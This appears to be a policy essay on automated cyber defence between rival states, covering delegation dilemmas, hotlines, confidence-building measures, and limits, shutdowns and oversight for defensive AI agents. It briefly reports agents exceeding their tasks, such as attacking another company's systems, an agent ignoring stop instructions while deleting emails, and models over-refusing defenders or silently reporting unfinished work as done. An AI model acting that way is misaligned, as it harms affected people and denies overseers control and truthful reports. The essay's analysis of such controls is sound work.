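If *x* is 4, delegation is a dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 otherwise. B faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both delegate and get 1, although both would get 3 if they kept approval. A promise to keep approval would not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

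If *x* is 2, neither side gains by exploiting a restrained opponent, and each side does best by matching the other's choice. This is a coordination problem, so trust matters. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B keeps approval. A scores 3*p* on average by keeping approval and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, by delegating, so keeping approval is better if *p* is above 50 per cent.

Fear can undo this even if neither side becomes more aggressive. If being the only slow side would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, A scores 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) by keeping approval, and needs to be more than 83 per cent sure that B will keep it too. That confidence would be hard to reach, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a rival's software waits for a person.

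Good automatic containment could make keeping human approval the dominant choice. Suppose it limits the harm from fast attacks enough to raise the slow side's score from 0 to 2, while *x* remains 2. If B keeps approval, A scores 3 by keeping it too and 2 by delegating. If B delegates, A scores 2 by keeping approval and 1 by delegating. Horowitz similarly argues that the surer a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the less reason it has to take risks with AI.

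The version governments face depends on how valuable they think speed is. When an attack takes months to prepare, saving a few minutes on approval should add little, so *x* should be low. But a commander who thinks the opening minutes will decide a war may set *x* above 3. Horowitz warns that fear of ever faster warfare could encourage pre-delegation.

### Which cyber actions buy time?

Supporters' claim that delegating in advance gives leaders time applies best to isolating one's own machines, blocking traffic and repairing flaws. These actions limit the damage, don't require anyone to know who is attacking and, unlike a Patriot launch, can usually be reversed. But they give leaders time only if leaders can still communicate, and software that disconnected a defence ministry's own network could prevent that.

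Retaliation fits the critics' claim. Wiping a rival's government servers does not restore a hospital's records, and the decision to do it depends on who was responsible for the attack and what they intended, which may take days to establish. If the attack is already contained, a government loses little by waiting to find out.

Disabling a foreign server that is directing an attack can both give leaders time and take it away. It may stop the damage, which gives them time to deal with the attacker. But if the server belongs to somebody in a third country, leaders may have to explain the strike to that country's government at once. Sometimes blocking the server's traffic at home will stop the attack just as well, and then automating the strike gains no time. The case for automating it is strongest when malware already inside the network would keep doing damage unless its controller went offline,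 and when officials have recently checked who owns the server.

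## Can hotlines and confidence-building measures work during an automated exchange?

If a government's software disables a server in another country, somebody has to explain this to the other government, preferably before it responds. Several channels already exist for such messages. Diplomats call them confidence-building measures, agreed practices that reduce misunderstanding between states. People have to read, translate and check each message, so an answer takes minutes at best and sometimes days.

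### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three links for cyber incidents, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes:

- Their computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks, would exchange technical signs of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory.
- For formal questions about an incident, the governments would use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which date from 1987. Staff are on duty around the clock at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow.
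- In a crisis, the US cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line.

On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US election, President Obama used the second link to warn Russia against interfering in the vote. The link carries emails and attachments, according to NBC Philadelphia, though journalists called it the "Red Phone". The State Department's centre sent the warning on a template designed for crises, according to press reports collected by VOA. The staff in Moscow then had to pass it to someone with the authority to answer.

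The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages in this exchange, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The United States raised the scanning of state election systems and then sent technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same activity. Emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) quotes an NBC report in which a US intelligence official called the American message "muddled" because it gave no clear warning of the consequences.

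The link worked, but using an official channel did not make Moscow's denial more believable. The older method was no faster. On 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, had given the Russian ambassador a written warning for President Putin, and the reply took about a week.

It is unclear how much of the 2013 arrangement still functions. In April 2022 Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said Washington had closed its cybersecurity channel with Moscow. The nuclear centres continued to operate, and in November 2024 Russia used them to tell the United States that it was about to fire a new type of missile at Ukraine. The Kremlin said the notice had gone out automatically, 30 minutes before the launch.

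### The line to Beijing

The US–China cyber hotline has a narrower purpose. Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed to it in September 2015 as part of a dialogue on cybercrime, so that senior officials could step in if one side was unhappy with how the other had handled a request for help. It opened in 2016, and in October 2017 the two governments said they would keep using it for urgent cases. The dialogue then lapsed, and the hotline's current status is unclear.

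Other US–Chinese channels have failed when Washington tried to use them. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In a conflict over an automated cyberattack, Beijing might again choose not to respond until its leaders had agreed on a position.

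### The contact lists in Europe and at the UN

Between 2013 and 2016, the 57 member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia, adopted 16 non-binding measures on cyber risks. Under the eighth, each state names people the others can contact about an incident. By 2023 all but one had done so, according to the OSCE. Its staff test the network with exercises that range from simple questions to scenarios that require contacts from different countries to work together.

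The OSCE reports that 98 per cent of its members had implemented at least one of its 16 confidence-building measures by 2022.

The United Nations opened a similar global directory on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had named a contact. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 report by UN experts, 11 years before the directory opened. More than 120 states had joined by October 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). States can name both diplomatic and technical contacts.

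The UN's disarmament office tests the directory by emailing everybody on it without warning. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) includes the office's account of the test on 10 December 2024. Of 281 contacts, 179 (64 per cent) replied within the 48 hours allowed, 22 replied late, 67 never replied, and 13 are unaccounted for in the figures. In 20 of the 112 states then taking part, nobody replied. The official who presented these results asked contacts to save the office's address so that the next test would not go to their junk mail.

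These tests show whether the addresses work. They provide little evidence of speed in an emergency, since the office did not report how many people answered within an hour. An exercise in March 2025 was closer to real use. Contacts had three hours to exchange information online about a fictional incident, but they used only English, so they did not need translation.

The working group that created the directory finished in July 2025, and a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism took over its work. The forum held its first full session in July 2026 and has scheduled its first specialist meetings for 7–11 December, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. At the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina said that states needed to trust the directory enough to use it, as well as test it regularly. Vanuatu complained that small countries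 rely on the same few officials for every new channel. Australia wanted states to use the directory in good faith and not overwhelm one another's contacts with requests.

### Two clocks

The table compares a fairly quick exchange of messages with two automated exchanges. The software replies every ten seconds in one and every 128 seconds in the other, which is the pace of Microsoft's Defender at QNET. The times for the human steps are assumptions, except for the fourth, which uses the 50 minutes Amazon's engineers took to find the first fault in their own systems in 2025.

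| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes elapsed | Replies so far, one every 10 seconds | Replies so far, one every 128 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the exchange and tell a senior official | 10 | 10 | 60 | 4 |
| Approve and send a message | 15 | 25 | 150 | 11 |
| Translate it and find somebody who can act on it | 15 | 40 | 240 | 18 |
| Check whether the receiving side's software was involved | 50 | 90 | 540 | 42 |
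| Approve, translate and send an answer | 20 | 110 | 660 | 51 |

At either pace, the answer would come too late to affect the first exchange, which would probably have died out or run out of targets by then. At one automated reply every ten seconds, more than 17,000 replies could occur within the UN's 48-hour limit.

A hotline would be fast enough if each counterattack required a new break-in. Claude needed one to four hours per weakness in the 2025 espionage campaign. At that speed, the software could counterattack at most once before the other government answered the hotline message, and the two governments could agree to stop before the next one. A hotline is therefore less useful the more access each side has gained in advance.

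The channel also has to keep working during the exchange. A foreign ministry that disconnects its network to keep an intruder out may cut off the email account its UN contact relies on. A telephone number or a separate link, like the one between the nuclear centres, would help.

### What a late message can still do

After an automated exchange ends, leaders still have to decide whether to order a further attack themselves. A message that arrives two hours later can affect that decision. One government might explain that it was using its software to block an intruder and gave no order to damage a power station. It could also say which systems the software had entered, so that the other side's engineers would know where to look and would be less likely to mistake leftover code for preparations for another attack.

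A message could also help stop a second round. Each side may be reluctant to switch off its automated replies first, in case the other's software keeps attacking. Officials could propose that both switch them off at the same time, say 18:00, and restrict their software to defending their own networks. Neither could inspect the other's systems, but each would soon notice if the attacks continued.

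The third use is to tell the victim that an attack was a malfunction. This is harder, because the government has to know that its software was responsible and then persuade the victim that nobody ordered the attack.

### Would anyone believe "our system did it"?

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that existing cyber norms and confidence-building measures assume that a person intended each action. UN discussions have addressed what states are responsible for, but not how to interpret a defence system that automatically blocks traffic abroad. Private companies will run most of these systems, so the government that receives a complaint may know nothing about the software involved. UNIDIR (2026) reports that a UN advisory board is considering how confidence-building measures could apply to new technologies.

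The criticism is fair about the recent cyber texts but goes too far when applied to crisis diplomacy. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, notes that the original Moscow–Washington hotline was meant partly to reduce the danger from accidents. In 1971 the two governments also promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Governments have therefore long had a way to tell each other that an incident was unintended, but they have difficulty proving it.

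An Indian missile landed in Pakistan on 9 March 2022, and India waited two days before announcing that a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately, called the explanation simplistic and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, so its first explanation had been incomplete. Pakistan did not retaliate, which is encouraging, but the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan could see that no others were following it. A government might be less patient if a cyberattack had just cut power to its hospitals.

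A government can also deny an attack sincerely and be wrong. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own agents were responsible. A government in that position might have used the hotline to deny responsibility. When it later admitted that its software was to blame, the victim would have good reason to think it had lied. "We do not know yet and are checking" would be a better first message, though an angry victim might hear it as an evasion.

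#### Making the excuse cost something

A government's claim that its software malfunctioned is weak evidence if the government risks nothing by making it. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack was a malfunction. If the government would blame its software whether or not it had ordered the attack, the claim gives the victim no new information, and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

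Now suppose the message comes with an offer to switch off the software, pay for the damage and hand over its records. As an invented example, say 80 per cent of governments that had suffered a real malfunction would make this offer, but only 10 per cent of those that had attacked on purpose. If the chance of a malfunction was 20 per cent before the message, the combined probabilities are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a malfunction with an offer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a deliberate attack with one. The offer therefore raises the chance of a malfunction to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 67 per cent, which shows why it matters more than the wording of the message.

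Yazdinejad and colleagues want automated defences to keep cryptographically protected logs that a third party can check. The third party could confirm that nobody had altered a record after the software made it, but could not rule out that a government had withheld some records or that an officer had deliberately written a rule to "malfunction" against a particular target. A government may also refuse to share the logs because they reveal where its sensors are and how it got into other people's networks.

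#### Could governments abuse it?

Pleil points out that some states already use outside groups, such as cyber mercenaries, so that they can plausibly deny involvement. Software offers a similar excuse. A government could order an attack and blame a program, or it could supervise an aggressive program so loosely that it could later say truthfully that nobody had ordered that particular attack. The second abuse is harder to expose because the government's statement is true.

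The law already provides a partial answer, since on Schmitt's view a state is responsible for what its software does even if nobody foresaw it. If victims insisted on that rule, a state that said "our system did it" might persuade them not to escalate but would still have to pay compensation. The excuse would also become less believable with repetition, and few people would accept it after a third malfunction against the same rival in a year. The drawback is that a government that might owe a lot of compensation has a reason to stay silent after a real accident, when an early admission would be most useful.

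### What could governments agree beforehand?

#### Notice of automated defences

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators warn neighbours whose networks an automatic action may affect, and that countries agree in advance on what automated systems may do and on common terms for describing those actions. Their example is an electricity grid that crosses a border. Such grids are probably the easiest place to start, since their operators already have to cooperate to keep the power on.

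Rival governments would object to disclosing what triggers their defences, because an attacker who knows the trigger can avoid it or set it off on purpose. Dominioni records that a few states at the UN suggested more openness about cyber capabilities, but no others took up the idea. Attempts to agree on a common glossary also failed, partly because some delegations thought it would take too long.

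A government could keep its triggers secret and announce only an outer limit, such as a promise that its automatic defences will never act outside its own networks. Inspectors could not reliably confirm that it was keeping the promise, because a software update could change the defences overnight. But a rival hit within seconds of an incident would have strong grounds to say the government had broken its promise.

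#### Targets that are off limits

NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reports on discussions between American and Russian experts about rules the two countries could adopt to keep a cyberattack from causing a nuclear crisis. The experts agreed that nuclear weapons systems need protection from cyber threats and that the two governments must cooperate on this even while relations are bad. American and Russian writers for Russia Matters thought mistrust ruled out a binding treaty for the time being, but they wanted each side to understand the other's red lines much better.

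An exact list of forbidden networks would show an enemy where to find them. A general description, such as "nuclear command and control", reveals less but could lead to mistakes about systems that also serve conventional forces. States may also break the rules they agree to. In July 2015, UN experts from 20 countries, including Russia, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law or harm one another's response teams. That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

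#### Warnings that machines can read

Only a warning that software can send and process would be fast enough to affect a ten-second exchange. When a program blocked foreign traffic, it could send the other country's response team a standard notice saying that the action was automatic, what it affected, when it would expire and whom to call. The other side's software could then wait for a person before responding. Russia's automatic missile notice to the United States in 2024 is a loose precedent, although people presumably read that one.

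Yazdinejad and colleagues support shared notification protocols and standard reports, and Malaysia has raised shared technical standards at the UN. But progress has been slow. Some states objected to adding real-time information sharing to the directory, and according to Dominioni, states have yet to agree on a standard template even for messages between people. Côte d'Ivoire supports a template but warned in July that it must not slow down contacts in an emergency.

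A more serious objection is that an attacker could send a false notice so that the victim's software would hold back while the attack continued. A digital signature would prove who sent the notice but not that it was true. A sensible design would therefore let a notice delay retaliation but never switch off defences on the recipient's own network.

#### Joint exercises

Of these proposals, exercises have the widest support. Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines endorsed them at the July session, and Russia announced an initiative for cyber exercises under UN auspices to help developing countries, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information security association. Early proposals for exercises won little support at the UN, where some delegations worried about sovereignty and misuse. Dominioni finds that exercises became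 acceptable once supporters presented them as tests of the directory.

The UN's description of the March 2025 exercise does not mention automated systems. In a future exercise, each team could face a scenario in which its software has already acted abroad, its logs are incomplete, and a rival is demanding an explanation within the hour. This would show how long officials take to discover that their own side was responsible, the step in the table whose length is most uncertain. Armed forces would probably not bring their real software or procedures, so the results would apply mainly to diplomats and response teams.

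#### Talks between the United States and China on AI

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify compliance and did not cover cyber operations.

A similar statement that a person must approve any cyber retaliation would be harder to agree on. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches required neither side to give up much, since neither had announced plans to do otherwise. But the US Army is already planning AI agents that would attack foreign networks, and its commanders might have to give up some of that programme. China and the United States would also have equal difficulty checking each other's compliance. American officials have complained that Beijing sees crisis channels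 as a seat belt that encourages the United States to drive faster. A promise to restrict both sides' software would at least address that objection better than another hotline would.

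## What limits could stop an automated response from running away?

A government or company can restrict its own software without waiting for a rival to agree. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 experts about autonomous cyber defence and concluded that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. They also questioned whether software should ever take some risky actions alone, such as permanently wiping a user's computer. They wanted policymakers to match an agent's authority to the risk of each decision, and perhaps to vary it with the threat, as the US military does with its DEFCON alert levels. Two of them, Anna Knack and Ant Burke, returned to the subject in a 2024 briefing paper, *Autonomous Cyber Defence: Authorised bounds for autonomous agents*.

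*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme, based on an idea from self-driving cars. Regulators can require a car's maker to state the conditions in which the car may drive itself. Under the scheme, a company would state which machines its software may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. In the paper's example, the software may isolate a test machine without human approval, but needs two people's approval to act on the accounts that run live services.

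### Acting only at home, and only reversibly

The simplest limit is to let software act without human approval only on its owner's network, and only in ways the owner can undo. This prevents a response loop between states, because nothing the software does reaches the other side. It barely slows the response, since the owner can isolate a laptop or block an address without anyone else's permission.

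A company may discover too late that it cannot undo an action quickly. Kang and colleagues would make it rehearse and time each reversal, and suspend the software's authority if a rehearsal failed or took too long. Even a perfect reversal may not prevent harm, as they show with two invented failures:

- An agent sees a server renaming huge numbers of files, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The activity is a planned data migration. The reversal works and the logs are complete, but customers lose the service for a while because nobody gave the agent the migration schedule.
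- Maintenance upsets a company's clocks, so staff members' one-time login codes stop working. An agent takes the failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's access. People hear about it only afterwards.

For the second case, Kang and colleagues would bar the software from company-wide revocation but still let it take milder measures, such as slowing login attempts. An attacker can exploit this limit by faking an attack so that the defender disconnects its own machines. The attacker also keeps its server abroad and can try again from there.

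### Caps and expiry dates

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that run large networks. The design limits how many devices one action may affect, how often agents may act, and how many devices they may affect at once. Suppose a company with 10,000 machines allows 20 automatic isolations an hour. A faulty update like McAfee's in 2010 would disconnect 20 machines before somebody had to check, rather than perhaps all 10,000.

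Real ransomware on 200 machines would also exceed the cap, and at 20 an hour the software would need ten hours to isolate them all. An attempt at a twenty-first isolation within an hour should therefore page an operator who can raise the limit. An attacker might set off 20 false alarms first to use up the allowance, so the company could reserve part of the allowance for its most important machines. The cap also has to cover all the agents together, because 50 agents with 20 isolations each could disconnect 1,000 machines an hour.

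Expiry dates can stop permission from outlasting the situation it was meant for, as the American orders for striking China did until 1968. Yazdinejad and colleagues would end automatic authority after a fixed time unless a person renewed it. Renewing it beforehand avoids delay during an attack. But an attacker can wait for a one-hour block to lapse and then return. Software could safely extend a block while the hostile traffic continued, but a person should renew the general permission to act. If an attacker cut communications and nobody could renew that permission, the software could keep its existing blocks and take no new action abroad.

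### A pause and a second opinion before acting abroad

Under a compulsory pause, software can prepare an operation against a foreign server but cannot launch it until a fixed period has passed and a named person has approved it. Like a circuit breaker in a financial market, the pause gives people time to find out what is happening. A government can adopt one without its opponent's agreement. If it waits six hours before each reply, it can make at most four replies a day, however fast its opponent's software is. The opponent could still attack repeatedly without waiting for replies, but the two systems could not provoke each other into escalating within minutes.

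The rule delays the response by the full six hours, and an attacker who knows about it can move to a new server every five. This matters little if blocks at home are holding, but a government might want a narrow emergency exception for cases where malware inside the network will go on doing damage until its controller goes offline.

Requiring separate confirmation of the attacker's identity guards against false flags. A second team, which has not seen the first team's conclusion, must identify the attacker from a different kind of evidence. In the earlier crisis example, an informant's report raised confidence far more than another technical clue did. Confirmation can take days, and an attacker who plants enough conflicting clues may prevent it. A government that required it would sometimes fail to retaliate against a guilty state, but could still contain the attack.

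### Stopping the software and recording what it did

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to keep an emergency shutdown for AI agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The warning came after a government-backed safety assessment in July 2026 found 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. Owners also have to test the shutdown, because an agent may not stop when told to. The United Nations University recounts a Meta researcher's report that an agent began deleting emails from an inbox and ignored instructions to stop.

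An agent may misread or disregard a typed instruction to stop. A dependable way to stop it works from outside, for example by cancelling the agent's passwords. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to do this. If each failed 5 per cent of the time, both would fail together once in 400 attempts, but two switches that relied on the same network could both fail whenever that network did.

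They also propose using past staff response times to estimate the chance that a qualified person could step in before an action took effect. If staff usually needed a minute and the action took 12 seconds, as at QNET, that chance would be close to zero, and the switch could stop only the next action. An intruder who reached the switch could turn off the defence, so a halt should leave ordinary firewall rules running.

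Lohn and colleagues suggest that a defender may also be able to give people time by slowing its network down or running it manually during an attack. This slows the intruder too, though it means worse service for the network's users.

Logs help a government work out whether its own software was responsible for a runaway response, but they cannot stop one. Kang and colleagues recommend sending each alert, command and override, along with the version of the model in use, through a one-way link to a store that the agent cannot rewrite. Logging this way takes almost no time. But if attackers could read the store, they would learn exactly what triggers a response. Making the log tamper-proof also doesn't prevent an intruder from forging evidence before it is recorded.

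### One intrusion, decision by decision

At 02:00 on a Sunday, an intruder enters an imaginary national electricity company with a contractor's stolen password. The country's military cyber command is helping to defend the company, and the two have agreed on this table in advance:

| Action | Who decides | Limits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the contractor's laptop and suspend the account | Software | 20 isolations an hour; ends after four hours unless renewed | The software acts anyway |
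| Block the intruder's server, which is in a neighbouring country, at the company's boundary | Software | Ends after an hour unless the traffic continues | The software acts anyway |
| Disconnect a control-room server | Operator | A second engineer agrees; staff can run the substations by hand | Restrict the server's traffic and call the next person |
| Disable the foreign server with its government's consent | Commander | Six-hour pause; ownership checked; reversible method | Keep blocking it at home |
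| Disable the foreign server without that consent | Head of government | As above, with legal advice | Keep blocking it at home |
| Retaliate against the state responsible | Head of government | Separate confirmation of attribution | Do nothing |

The software finishes the first two steps by 02:03, without needing to know who the intruder is. At 02:05 it detects malware on the control-room server and pages the operator, who answers at 02:17, gets a colleague's agreement and disconnects the server. At 03:00 the commander proposes to disable the foreign server and asks the neighbouring government for its consent, which starts the six-hour pause. At 05:30 that country's response team reports that the server belongs to a clinic whose booking system the intruder had hijacked. The team removes the malware on its own, and the commander cancels the operation. The head of government can take days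 to decide whether to do anything more.

The weak point in the table is the 12 minutes before the operator answered, when the malware could have cut off electricity to customers. The company could let software disconnect the control-room server, but then a false alarm might leave its engineers unable to see the grid. It could instead pay somebody to be awake on Sunday mornings, which would shorten the wait without giving the software more authority.

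### Do agents work within such limits?

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tests a strict version of the approved list. A language model investigates an alert by searching a limited set of records, but cannot change anything itself. It must end with a report in a fixed format that names an action and a target. Ordinary software checks the format, confirms that the action is on the list and only then carries it out. The only permitted action in the tests was to block a network connection.

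The agents contained one simulated ransomware attack in 13 of 18 trials, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions. Every block hit the right target. In four of the other trials, the software rejected the model's report because it was missing or malformed, and in the fifth, the model did not classify the attack as confirmed. In all five, the attacker took over seven machines and stole four files.

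| Model | Attacks contained |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 6 |

Because of the strict format, the software did nothing in one failed trial, where Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports along the way but left out the final one. Accepting an earlier report might have stopped the attack, but it might also have meant acting on a conclusion the model had since abandoned. The newest of the three models did not have this problem, which suggests that such failures will become less common.

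Barbieri and colleagues ran no trials without an attack, so they cannot say how often the agents would block innocent traffic. They also did not test the same models without the restrictions. The list limits what a deceived agent can do, but would not stop it from blocking the wrong server. They checked whether the target appeared in the records the agent had seen, but only after the trials. That check would not catch every deception, because an intruder can put an innocent address into the records.

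*CyberLLM* (2026), a design for defending cars, gives the model less freedom. A fixed playbook sets the main steps, and the model may only suggest additions. A separate guard then checks, among other things, that the information behind each action came from an authenticated source. The guard can block an action but cannot add one, so an attacker who misled the model could not use it to get past the fixed rules.

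Zhang and colleagues restrict the order of an agent's actions, so that after a first alert it must gather evidence before making a disruptive response. Their system caught about 96 per cent of the attacks in its dataset. However, at the company in the earlier example, which has a million harmless events a day, its false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent would mean 18,000 false alarms daily. Restricting the agent's steps helps, but it would not make this detector accurate enough to disconnect machines without approval.

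### The case against fixed limits

A determined attacker can discover fixed limits by trial and error and plan around them. In the company that Kang and colleagues describe, the software may advise but not act when its information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date. An intruder could strike during maintenance or break the connection to the maintenance calendar. If the rules forbid automatic action against hospitals' machines, a hijacked hospital server becomes an attractive base for attacks.

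Limits also bind only the side that adopts them. Safety training can make a language model refuse defenders' requests, while attackers can choose a model without such training. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that the models it tested refused 43.8 per cent of defenders' requests for help securing systems and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail silently and report the job as done. Telling a model that it is an authorised defender may even make refusals more likely.

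These objections are strongest against limits inside the defender's own network, where a few minutes can decide whether an attack succeeds. A company can answer some of them by keeping its thresholds secret and varying them. If the cap on isolations moved unpredictably between 10 and 30 an hour, an attacker could not be sure when the software had reached it. Lohn and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving agents more autonomy in exceptional circumstances. That would help in a real emergency, but an attacker could stage an emergency to make the software do more damage.

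The objections are weaker against limits on acting abroad. An attacker who knows that a government's software never strikes foreign servers can keep attacking from them, but still has to get past the blocks at home. The government can't deter attackers with instant retaliation, but it can retaliate later, when it has a better idea of whom to hit.

### Who checks the limits?

Outsiders currently have little say in these limits. Lohn and colleagues found in 2023 that companies, not policymakers, were deciding how much autonomy to allow, and that commercial secrecy made their reasons hard to examine. In the US Army, a board inside Army Cyber Command decides what its agents may do unsupervised. Kang and colleagues propose that companies using automated defences report incidents to a regulator in stages, within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

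Congress receives notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, but an automated exchange would probably be over by then. Legislators could learn more by seeing the authorisation table before anyone switched the software on. After that, regular reports could show how often the software had reached its caps, how many of its actions people had reversed and when someone had last tested the halt. A closed committee could receive all this without revealing the thresholds to attackers. Governments may still resist, as the White House did when members of Congress spent more than a year asking to see NSPM-13.

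Legal review is another check. Countries that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined, but its armed forces review weapons too, and US law requires the Pentagon to give Congress the combined results of its cyber weapon reviews every quarter. An AI agent is hard to review because a new model or a reworded instruction can change what it does. Reviewing every update would be very slow. Lawyers could instead review the list of permitted actions and the software that enforces it, which change less often, and repeat the review whenever someone adds an action. They would still need test results for each new model, since a permitted action can be unlawful against the wrong target.

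Governments could also extend their rules on autonomous weapons to cyberspace, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes. The best argument for having senior officials review autonomous software as well as drones is that a program can do as much harm. But a rule that covered all autonomous cyber software would send firewalls and antivirus updates to the same officials, who would either delay routine defence or approve everything without reading it. A narrower rule could require senior review only for software that can choose a target outside its owner's networks and act on it without a person's approval. This would exempt Microsoft's Defender but cover the army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents if commanders let them neutralise targets without approval.
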